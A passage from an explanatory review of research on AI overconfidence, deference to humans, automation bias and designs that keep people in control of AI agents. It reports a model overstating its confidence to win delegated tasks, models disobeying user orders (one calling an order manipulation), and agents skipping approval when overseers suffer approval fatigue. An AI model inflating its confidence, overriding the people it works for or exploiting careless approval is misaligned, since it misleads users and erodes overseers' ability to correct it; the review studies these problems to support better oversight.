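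It is unclear how often models exaggerate in this way outside experiments. Arghal and colleagues tested a single model, gpt-oss-120b. They told it in the prompt that it was a "strategic" agent, that it would earn a fee for each delegated task and that its reports did not have to be true. The experiment shows that the model can overstate its confidence to win tasks when the instructions encourage it. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback could unintentionally create a similar incentive, but they did not test this.

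### Models that give way

Models often give in to people who disagree with them, which suggests that overconfidence doesn't reliably make them seek influence. *The Pushback Paradox* tested twelve models with a game based on an experiment in which children could have one marshmallow immediately or two later. In one version, the model would get two marshmallows if it waited, but the user ordered it to take one now. In the other, the model could collect a marshmallow in each of 15 rounds or receive three at the end, and the user ordered it to wait.

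Seven of the twelve models mostly obeyed both orders and nearly always cited the order as their reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 waited for the larger reward in the first version and waited when the user told them to in the second, so the user could stop them from acting but could not push them into a bad choice. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini usually disobeyed both orders. The remaining model, a small Qwen model, misunderstood when the game ended.

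The researchers did not measure confidence, but the better option was easy to calculate, so the models had good reason to be sure of it. Most still did as the user said, so being sure that one option is better is not enough to make a model override an instruction. However, the stakes were low, because the marshmallows went to the model and obeying did the user no harm. A model might behave differently if it believed obeying would hurt the user.

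The two models that disobeyed both orders may have done so for reasons unrelated to overconfidence. GPT-5-mini did not overrate itself on average, yet it was also the most willing to act alone in the escalation study. Claude Opus 4.6 disobeyed the order to wait in 19 of 20 trials, and in 11 of those it called the order a test or an attempt at manipulation. Its successor, Opus 4.7, obeyed the same order every time. Such a large change between releases suggests that training can alter this behaviour, whether or not the developer intended it to.

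A model can be both overconfident and easily persuaded. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then showed each model advice from another AI, along with that AI's stated accuracy, and let the model change its answer. The other AI was fictional, so the researchers could choose its advice.

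Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its original answer, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid it. Seeing its own answer raised its confidence by about 21 points, although the answer gave it no new information. This resembles the bias described earlier, in which models had more confidence in an answer that appeared to be their own.

But the model also overreacted to disagreement. When its original answer was hidden, opposing advice reduced its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice had roughly the right effect. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

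(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

so it should keep its answer. If it reacted 2.6 times too strongly, its confidence would fall to about 36% and it would switch.

Even when the advice had a stated accuracy of 50%, no better than a coin toss, the model switched more than half the time if its initial confidence was below about 77%. More confident models were generally less likely to switch, and their resistance rose quickly above a certain level of confidence. Confidence seems to make models less likely to give in to disagreement, as the causal story predicts, but the researchers measured confidence and did not change it independently.

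The advice in that experiment came from a supposed AI, and models may treat people differently. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models moral dilemmas, then presented each model with a position it had not chosen and varied who was said to hold it. GPT-4o switched to that position 91% of the time when the prompt attributed it to GPT-4o's own earlier answer, 44% when the prompt attributed it to the user and 17% when the prompt attributed it to another AI.

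Newer models were harder to sway. GPT-5.4 adopted the planted position only 12% of the time even when the prompt presented it as the model's own earlier answer. In another experiment, three other agents argued with the model. When all three disagreed with it, the two less capable models ended with less than 50% confidence in their original position in 91.5% of trials, compared with 41.5% for the five more capable models. Newer models may be less prone to yielding too easily, but these results don't show that they resist for good reasons. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, and the models were also more willing to accept views close to their own, regardless of how good the argument was.

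Wang and Koch recorded how confident the models were at the start but did not alter it. GPT-4o's initial confidence made no statistically clear difference to how far it moved towards an opposing view, so confidence may matter less for moral judgments than it did for the latitudes of cities.

A model that backs down when criticized can still make too many decisions that belong to people. If it acts without asking, it never receives the objection that would have changed its decision. A model that is very confident until someone contradicts it could therefore seem deferential in conversation and still do a great deal on its own.

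### An experiment that would test causation

A direct test would change only an agent's confidence in its own judgment and observe whether it seeks more influence. Suppose a coding agent and an engineer with known track records work on a series of patches. Researchers could randomly raise or lower the agent's confidence, for example through activation steering. They would then have to check that this changed the agent's private estimate of its own accuracy, but not its actual accuracy or its estimate of the engineer's accuracy.

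The agent would need realistic opportunities to gain influence. It could install a patch without asking, accept standing permission to install later ones, or try to talk the engineer out of an objection. The researchers could check whether it mentioned evidence that supported her. They should not reward it for being chosen, because it might then exaggerate its confidence to get more work.

Steering might just make the agent bolder. To rule this out, the researchers should also test a random push of the same strength and a push that makes the agent sound more assertive without changing its estimate. In another group, they could lower the agent's opinion of the engineer without changing its opinion of itself. In the planning example, an agent that underrated the engineer was willing to give up more for influence than one that overrated itself, and this group would show whether real models behave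 the same way.

The theory also predicts when the effect should appear. Raising the agent's confidence should make little difference if the agent knows that the engineer is always right and that asking her has no downside. It should matter more if she sometimes makes mistakes or takes a long time to answer. The agent should also give up more for lasting authority than for control over one patch.

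Finally, the researchers could show the agent convincing evidence that the engineer is the better judge. If the agent sought influence because it was overconfident, it should start handing decisions back. If it accepts the evidence and still tries to keep control, it must have some other reason.

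## Do people give way to a confident AI?

An overconfident AI does less harm if the person working with it checks its work and overrules it when necessary. But people often follow a machine's advice without checking it, or miss problems because the machine didn't flag them. Psychologists call this automation bias and were already studying it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s.

### Missed problems and wrong advice

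Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how 80 students each completed eight simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges for 100 events, and had to press a button for each one. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always right.

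The aid gave no prompt during six of the events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these on average (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). These misses are called errors of omission. On six other occasions, the aid gave instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed them 3.92 times on average (65%). These are called errors of commission. Only one student never followed the wrong instructions, and 23% followed them every time.

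The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. What people say about a machine's reliability may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will check it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a similar discrepancy among pilots in a simulator. Almost all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire to look for. They said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

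Students with the aid still did better overall because it was right about most events. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100, compared with 84 for students without it. Automation bias can therefore occur even when a machine improves people's overall performance. The aid's instructions also didn't indicate how likely they were to be right, so people may give way to a machine even when its output includes no level of confidence.

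### Physicians and language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

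Physicians given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed suggestions scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the flawed suggestions lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. The course clearly did not make the physicians immune to flawed suggestions. It might still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

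*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that made its own mistakes, unlike that trial, in which half of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, read the AI's answers and the sources it cited, and could then revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

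When a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65% of the time. Physicians who judged that none of the AI's citations supported its wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one citation supported it did so in only 8 of 23. The researchers did not vary the citations at random, so physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. But the results suggest that apparent evidence can persuade experts to abandon a correct judgment.

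Experienced people seem somewhat less likely to give way to an AI when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

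Other experiments have found much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Those 560 include cases in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so the 7% isn't comparable with the 65% of wrong prompts that Skitka's students followed. The experts corrected 29 mistakes with the AI's help, fewer than the 38 correct judgments they abandoned. Time pressure didn't make them switch from right to wrong more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

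### What stated confidence adds

Unlike these experiments, *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and Lee, 2024) varied the AI's stated confidence. It kept the AI's accuracy at 70% and asked 252 people to identify the cities in photographs. Each participant gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and its stated confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The table shows the results for the half of participants who received no help in judging the AI.

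| AI's stated confidence | Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | Gain in accuracy from using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| Calibrated | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| Too high | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

People deferred to the overconfident AI more often than to the calibrated AI and benefited less from it. Their rate of misuse (following the AI when it was wrong and they had been right) was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the calibrated one. Only 26% of those who worked with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 64% thought its confidence was appropriate.

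The researchers told the other half of participants what kind of AI they had and gave them feedback during training. These participants were better at recognising miscalibration, but they trusted the AI less and rejected its suggestions, including good ones, so their results suffered too. Warning people that an AI is overconfident may therefore move them from trusting it too much to trusting it too little. To avoid both mistakes, they would have to work out how much to discount each suggestion, which is harder than discounting all of them.

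Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found an even larger effect in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. In eight puzzles, the AI expressed high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. In seven others, it did the reverse. The advice raised accuracy by 20 points in the first set and 2 in the second. On the researchers' measure of automation bias, participants scored about three times as high when the AI's confidence was misleading.

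This is closer to a test of discrimination than of calibration, the term Fregosi and colleagues use, because the AI's confidence either indicated which of its answers were wrong or was misleading. An AI that overstated its confidence by the same amount every time would still give people some idea of which answers to doubt. The two sets also contained different puzzles, which could account for some of the difference.

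A model can also seem more certain without giving a number. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### How people's own confidence shifts

How well deference works depends on both the person's judgment and the AI's, so it matters if working with an AI makes people worse at knowing when they are right. In the 2025 comparison of people and models, seeing a model's answer made people more overconfident. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a change lasts.

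In one study, 270 people predicted whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and rated their confidence each time. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was also about 80%. Participants were right about 64% of the time on their own.

While people worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's. The gap shrank by about 0.42 standard deviations, and it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start after they stopped working with it. The researchers expected the whole experiment to take only 30 minutes, so it does not show whether people would still be affected days later.

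Feedback reduced the shift. During the collaboration, the gap shrank by 0.32 standard deviations among participants who learned after each prediction whether they had been right, and by 0.53 among those who did not. In the final stage, the remaining change was still statistically significant only in the group without feedback. This makes sense if people adopt the AI's level of confidence partly because they lack a better guide to their own performance.

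The AI's 80% confidence in this experiment matched its own accuracy but was too high for most participants. Of the participants, 201 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, and moving towards its confidence made their calibration worse. A well-calibrated AI can therefore make people overconfident by being better at the task than they are. People who began more confident than the AI tended to become less confident, which improved their calibration.

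People who become more confident do not necessarily become more compliant. When the AI acted as an adviser, participants with worse calibration were less likely to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. The researchers think these participants' inflated confidence led them to rely more on their own judgment. An AI's confidence may therefore persuade someone to accept one answer but make them less willing to accept the next.

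The effect may also depend on which part of a task the AI takes over. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* reports that people doing diagnostic tasks were best calibrated when they worked without help. They became overconfident when they handed judgment to the AI, but underconfident when they handed over memory as well.

### When people ignore good advice

People can also give an AI too little influence. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in which some physicians could use a language model and others had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 physicians, those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model by itself scored 16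 points higher than the physicians without it.

People rely on their own confidence when deciding whether to listen to an AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 disagreements between people and an AI. People adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they were most confident. This is reasonable if their confidence is accurate. But in a study of 249 people described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have taken.

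In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems. On some questions, a team gave its own answer first, then saw two AIs' answers, confidence and explanations. The teams' initial answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 81%. Teams missed 3.7% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and they abandoned a correct answer because of the AIs 1.5% of the time.

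These errors were concentrated in particular situations, such as when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer. In that case, teams failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 61% of the time. Players seldom relied on the AIs' stated confidence, and when they did, they were right only about half the time.

On other questions, an AI could answer immediately on its team's behalf, and a wrong answer could lose points. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, and an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ. Its teammates muted it for the rest of the game, which stopped it from answering alone but still let them see its suggestions on the other questions. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting AIs than they would have by leaving them active, although they usually muted them later than they should have.

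### When exaggerated confidence helps

If people ignore good advice, an AI might help them by sounding more certain than it is. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tested this at Stanford in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022). They used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people respond to advice, then adjusted the AI's stated confidence to improve people's final decisions. They might raise 70% to 80%, for example. Their four tasks included identifying the period of a painting and detecting sarcasm. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) reports that exaggeration raised people's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the task.

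A simple calculation shows when this can happen. Let h be the person's accuracy alone, a the AI's accuracy, and s the share of disagreements in which she switches to the AI's answer. If she is equally likely to switch whether the AI is right or wrong, her final accuracy is

h + s(a − h)

If a person switches to an AI's answer more often when they disagree, she benefits if the AI is more accurate than she is and loses if it is less accurate. Suppose she is right 60% of the time on her own and the AI is right 80% of the time. If the AI's exaggerated confidence makes her switch in 70% of disagreements instead of 40%, the accuracy of her final answers rises from 68% to 74%. If the AI is right only 50% of the time, the same change lowers their accuracy from 56% to 53%.

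The Stanford result fits this explanation, because the AI was better than the participants and they had been using it too little. They often disregarded advice given at 60% to 70% confidence, even when the AI was more likely to be right than they were.

The results for the city photographs are harder to explain this way. People switched more often when the AI was overconfident but gained less. The calculation assumes that whether people switch doesn't depend on who is right, but calibrated confidence may have helped them choose which suggestions to accept. If exaggeration makes weak advice look strong, people can lose more by accepting bad suggestions than they gain by accepting more good ones.

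Exaggerating confidence is also hard to justify when the AI has to decide for itself whether to consult a person. Vodrahalli and colleagues recommend it only for systems that advise people, and say that AI acting largely on its own still needs calibrated uncertainty. A coding agent that used the inflated number to decide whether to consult the engineer would do so too rarely. Even when the AI only gives advice, the designer has to know that it is better than its users at the questions they ask. A user who knows something the AI doesn't may be the better judge in the cases where they disagree.

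### When approval stops being a check

An AI that gives advice or asks for approval leaves the decision with the human. But people who receive many requests may stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, accepting the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

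In 31 reports, the request lacked information that users needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. People chose which cases to write up, so the reports don't show how common careless approval is.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped their review when rushed. It concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or habit and is not good evidence that someone wants the agent to decide alone in future. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have identified this problem, known as approval fatigue, as a central weakness of human oversight.

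The hotel example shows how automatic approval affects a rational assistant. The confident Rob expects 40 from booking at once and 40.5 from asking an Alice who always answers correctly. Now suppose that Alice approves automatically with probability q and otherwise considers the question properly. Asking is then worth

q × 40 + (1 − q) × 40.5 = 40.5 − 0.5q

The advantage of asking over booking at once is 0.5(1 − q), which falls to zero as q approaches 1. Automatic approval never blocks a good booking, so it cannot by itself make asking worse than booking at once. But it leaves less benefit to make up for the time that asking takes. If each question involves a loss of 0.1, Rob asks only if q is below 80%.

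The less certain Rob from Russell's version has more to gain, because Alice's refusals prevent more harm:

| Chance of automatic approval | Gain from asking, confident Rob | Gain from asking, less certain Rob |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the less certain Rob's beliefs are right, so the confident Rob is overconfident. If Alice approves automatically 90% of the time and asking her carries a loss of 0.1, the confident Rob expects a net loss of 0.05 from asking, so he books the hotel without doing so. But asking would have left Alice 0.7 better off on average. An overconfident assistant will be too quick to skip asking, even though asking can be valuable when the person only occasionally checks.

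Automatic approval can also make an agent more confident than it should be. Suppose an agent is unsure whether 90% or 70% of its proposals are good, and someone approves 20 in a row. If she checks each one accurately, 20 straight approvals are about 150 times as likely if 90% are good as if 70% are. If she approves everything without checking, they are equally likely in both cases and so aren't evidence of how good the proposals are. An agent that wrongly assumes she is checking will treat her approvals as strong evidence of its competence.

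### Is there a self-reinforcing loop?

These results suggest a possible loop. A confident AI persuades people to comply, so they correct it less. The AI then has less evidence of its mistakes and less reason to ask people, and it becomes more confident or takes on more decisions. Researchers have observed some of these steps separately, but none of these experiments followed the whole loop.

The first step has the best support. Li, Yang and Lee varied only the AI's stated confidence, and people switched to its answers more often when it was higher. Good evidence also shows that people relying on a machine miss mistakes they would otherwise catch, as Skitka's students did. The evidence from coding agents is less direct, because it points to fatigue, habit and time pressure as the causes of careless approval. People might approve just as carelessly if the agent sounded unsure but asked as often.

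The last step is an inference from the theory. The simulated AI in the logic puzzles followed a script, and the income-prediction model did not learn from participants' reactions, so neither could become more confident because people agreed with it. A real agent could become more confident this way if it mistook compliance for agreement and either was trained on users' approvals or kept notes about them. An agent that understood approval fatigue would not make that mistake, but it might still correctly conclude that asking was pointless.

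Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe how overreliance could reinforce itself even if the AI does not change. People who let AI think for them may lose the skill and motivation to solve problems themselves, which could make them worse at judging when to trust the AI. They present this as a risk and do not report observing it.

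People can also stop giving way to a confident AI if they see it fail. The trivia players found out immediately when an AI was wrong, and they muted it. Over several rounds, they also became much better at choosing between two AIs that disagreed. But an engineer who approves a faulty patch from an AI may not learn of the fault for months, and by then she may have approved hundreds more.

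## Which designs allow for an AI's errors about itself?

An overconfident AI can't correct itself by introspection alone, because if it knew how far off its estimates were, it would already have changed them. Designers can instead score its estimates against what happened, adjust them using its past record, make it cautious enough to allow for some error, or have it defer to people however sure it is.

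### Rewarding honest estimates

The usual reward of one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one gives a model no incentive to express uncertainty. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model also state its confidence, and subtracted the Brier score (the squared error of that confidence) from the reward. A model that states a confidence of q earns 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and loses q² for a wrong one.

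To see why this rewards honesty, suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The average penalty is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model can't affect the first term by changing what it reports, and the second is smallest when q equals p. For example, a model that has a 65% chance of being right but claims 85% loses on average 0.2², or 0.04 points. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

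If training used only the penalty, a model could avoid it completely by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. Damani and colleagues prevent this by still awarding a point for a right answer. If an honest model's answer has a probability p of being right, the model earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

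Some other proper scoring rules don't have this advantage. The logarithmic score penalises a model by −ln of the probability it gave to what happened. An honest model with an even chance of being right would lose about 0.69 points, more than the half point it expects to earn for accuracy, so it would do better to give an answer it knew to be wrong.

The researchers trained a small Qwen model from Alibaba on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on the same kind of question and on six unfamiliar sets.

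| Training | Accuracy, familiar questions | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the below | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| The same, plus a second model trained to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
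| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

On familiar questions, the penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error and reduced accuracy by less than a point. On unfamiliar ones, the remaining error of 21 points could easily lead an agent to act when it should ask. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

Its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held up better. With the ordinary reward, the model's confidence was no better than chance at this (AUROC 0.50). With the penalty, the AUROC was 0.69 on familiar questions and 0.68 on unfamiliar ones. When tasks change, such a model's confidence may therefore still indicate which of its answers are the most doubtful, even if it no longer indicates how doubtful they are.

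Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on familiar questions fell only from 37 to 34 points.

The scoring rule rewards honesty only if nothing else in the reward depends on the stated confidence, q. Suppose a model also receives a bonus of b × q because people give more work to a model that sounds sure. Its best report is then p + b/2 rather than p, so a bonus of b = 0.2 leads it to overstate its chances by 10 percentage points. The fee for delegated tasks in Arghal and colleagues' experiment was such an incentive.

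### Correcting an estimate before acting on it

A designer can also leave the model as it is and adjust its estimates using its past results. Suppose a wrong action costs a company four times as much as asking the engineer, who is always right. By the escalation rule, a coding agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. The agent puts its chance at 85%, but in the past it has overstated its chances by 20 points. The corrected estimate is 65%, so it should ask. If asking costs 1, acting alone costs an average of 1.4 (0.35 × 4), while the agent's own estimate implies only 0.6.

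This takes a fair amount of data. If the agent was right 13 of the 20 times it said 85%, its true success rate could plausibly be from 43% to 82%, which might put it on either side of the threshold. If it was right 130 of 200 times, the range narrows to 58% to 71%.

Even a large record can mislead if it mixes different kinds of work. Suppose half of the agent's 85% estimates are for routine changes, which succeed 95% of the time, and half are for unusual ones, which succeed 35% of the time. The average success rate is still 65%, so the corrected agent asks about every change, for a loss of 1 per decision. With a separate correction for each kind of change, it would act alone on the routine ones and ask about the others, for an average loss of 0.6. A single correction is still better than none, since acting on every change gives an average loss of 1.4.

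Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* when they rescaled two models' confidence on several sets of questions. Rescaling reduced the calibration error for all the questions together, but the error within individual sets remained at 14 to 18 points.

A correction can also become too small when the agent's work shifts. Suppose the company starts giving the agent only unusual changes, on which it overstates its chances by 50 points. If the agent says 96%, the old correction lowers this to 76%, just enough for it to act alone, but its true chance is 46%. Someone has to notice that the work has shifted, and an agent that overrates its understanding of the work may not be the best judge of that.

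### Learning when to hand over

If an agent overstates every estimate by the same amount, a designer can correct for this without knowing the amount. She can look at past cases and choose the threshold that would have given the best results. In the example, she would find that the agent should ask whenever it states a confidence below 95%. This is a simple form of learning to defer, in which a system learns from the records of both the AI and the human which of them should decide each case.

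Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker rated each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of its ratings that agreed. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters.

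People were nevertheless more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences for which its confidence was 62% or less. They judged 71.3% of these correctly, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Handing these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked 62% because it worked about as well as any threshold on the sentences in the study, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones. When they also gave people search results and quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%. Showing people the AI's verdict and confidence as well led them to rely on the AI too much.

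Jain and colleagues attribute their success to two conditions. The AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated, and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Shi and colleagues found that these conditions do not always hold. They tested people and AI on 3,957 questions about AI safety, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. The plurality vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3%.

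People were right on 12.7% of the questions when Sonnet was wrong, so a system that always chose the better answer would have been right 78.0% of the time. None of the methods the researchers tried came close to this on average. They tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, and even with the best rule for each, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI alone. Sonnet's confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 and agreement among the human raters only 0.64, so neither was a very reliable sign of who was wrong.

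An agent could also hand over a task partway through instead of finishing it first. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a rule for a small model that can pass its work to a stronger one. The small model keeps a running estimate of its chance of success, b, which it updates as it writes. At the end of the task, it should hand over if

b < q − γ/L

where q is the chance that the stronger model is right, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the cost of a wrong answer. If the helper is always right, this is the same as the escalation rule. A fallible helper lowers the threshold. For example, if the engineer is right 95% of the time and a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the agent should ask below 70% instead of 75%.

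Earlier in the task, the decision to hand over must also account for the cost of finishing and the information the small model might gain by continuing. In Shaikh's simulations, a rule that ignored that information handed over 68% of tasks and was right 93.4% of the time, while the best rule handed over only 40% and was right 96.0% of the time.

Shaikh proves a limit on how much the small model's errors about itself can raise the average cost if it compares only handing over now with finishing alone. The increase is at most L times the average gap between the model's estimate and the best one it could make from the same evidence. In the earlier example, a gap of 20 points can add at most 0.8 to the average cost, and it actually adds 0.4.

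The rule performs badly when failures look like successes. In a simulation, Shaikh gave a growing share of the small model's failures the same signs of confidence as its successes. As that share rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The model needed help more often, but it handed over only 37% of tasks, down from 47%.

Shaikh also tested a simplified version on 257 programming tasks. The smaller of two coding models solved 62.3% of them alone. When it handed over any task for which its estimate fell below 50%, the pair solved 74.7%. The handovers came 29% of the way through on average. The model's estimate was hardly better than chance at first and improved as it wrote (the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.76), so an agent that asks early relies on weaker evidence. The helper in this test was a stronger model, and a person would probably find it harder to take over half-finished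 work.

### Caution about the unfamiliar

A cautious agent might avoid harm even if its estimates are wrong. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an idealised agent whose actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but which initially believes it could also receive a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of high rewards, it sees little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose. Whenever the best outcome it can expect falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor, either a person or a trusted AI.

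Suppose L is 999 and the agent thinks there is a probability ε that it will receive −999 from now on. The value of continuing is at most

1 × (1 − ε) − 999 × ε = 1 − 1,000ε

This falls to −1 when ε is 0.2%, so even a small suspicion of disaster is enough to make the agent hand over.

The suspicion comes from how the agent forms its beliefs. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any simple event that has never happened, some short program simulates an environment in which disaster follows it. The agent's past experience can't rule that program out, so novelty by itself makes the agent more pessimistic.

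Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent, when following its own plan, will never take an action that fits a given simple description of danger unless a mentor has already taken one. They also prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all the time. The agent learns from its mentors by letting them take over at random, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000.

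These guarantees limit what the agent can do. Each additional bit needed to describe the dangerous action doubles the L that the proof requires, and a larger L makes the agent more reluctant to try anything new. The agent can't tell good surprises from bad ones, so it may never achieve something that none of its mentors could. The mentors also have to be safe.

The proof assumes that the agent's beliefs include the true environment. This is a mild assumption for an agent that considers every computable possibility, but no real computer can do this. A practical version would have to approximate it, and the approximation might leave out the doubts that make the agent careful. For example, an agent that put ε at 0.01% instead of the correct 1% would value continuing at 0.9 instead of −9, and wouldn't call a mentor.

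### Caution that rises after losses

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a rule that adjusts an agent's caution according to the harm it does. The designer chooses a safe default action, such as doing nothing or asking, and several overseers that rate each possible action. The overseers can be weaker models or simple checks. The agent then picks the action with the highest value of

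U − λΔ

where U is how good the agent thinks the action is, Δ is how differently the overseers rate it from the default, and λ is the level of caution. After each action, λ changes by

η × (loss − α)

where the loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose η is 0.3 and α is 5%. Each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions offset one harmful one. If harm occurs more often than once in 20 actions, λ keeps rising until the agent always chooses the default.

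This limits the long-run rate of harm even if the agent is badly overconfident, because the rule responds to what happened rather than to what the agent predicted. But the guarantee takes time to become useful. If λ starts at 0 and the agent reliably chooses the default once λ reaches 3, the average rate of harm over n actions is at most 5% + 11/n. This bound is 16% over the first 100 actions and 6% over the first 1,100.

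Overman and Bayati tested the rule on 300 software problems. For each one, a coding agent wrote three patches. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of containing a security flaw that the researchers had asked for. The default was the patch that took the least work.

| Tolerated rate of flawed patches | Actual rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
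| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
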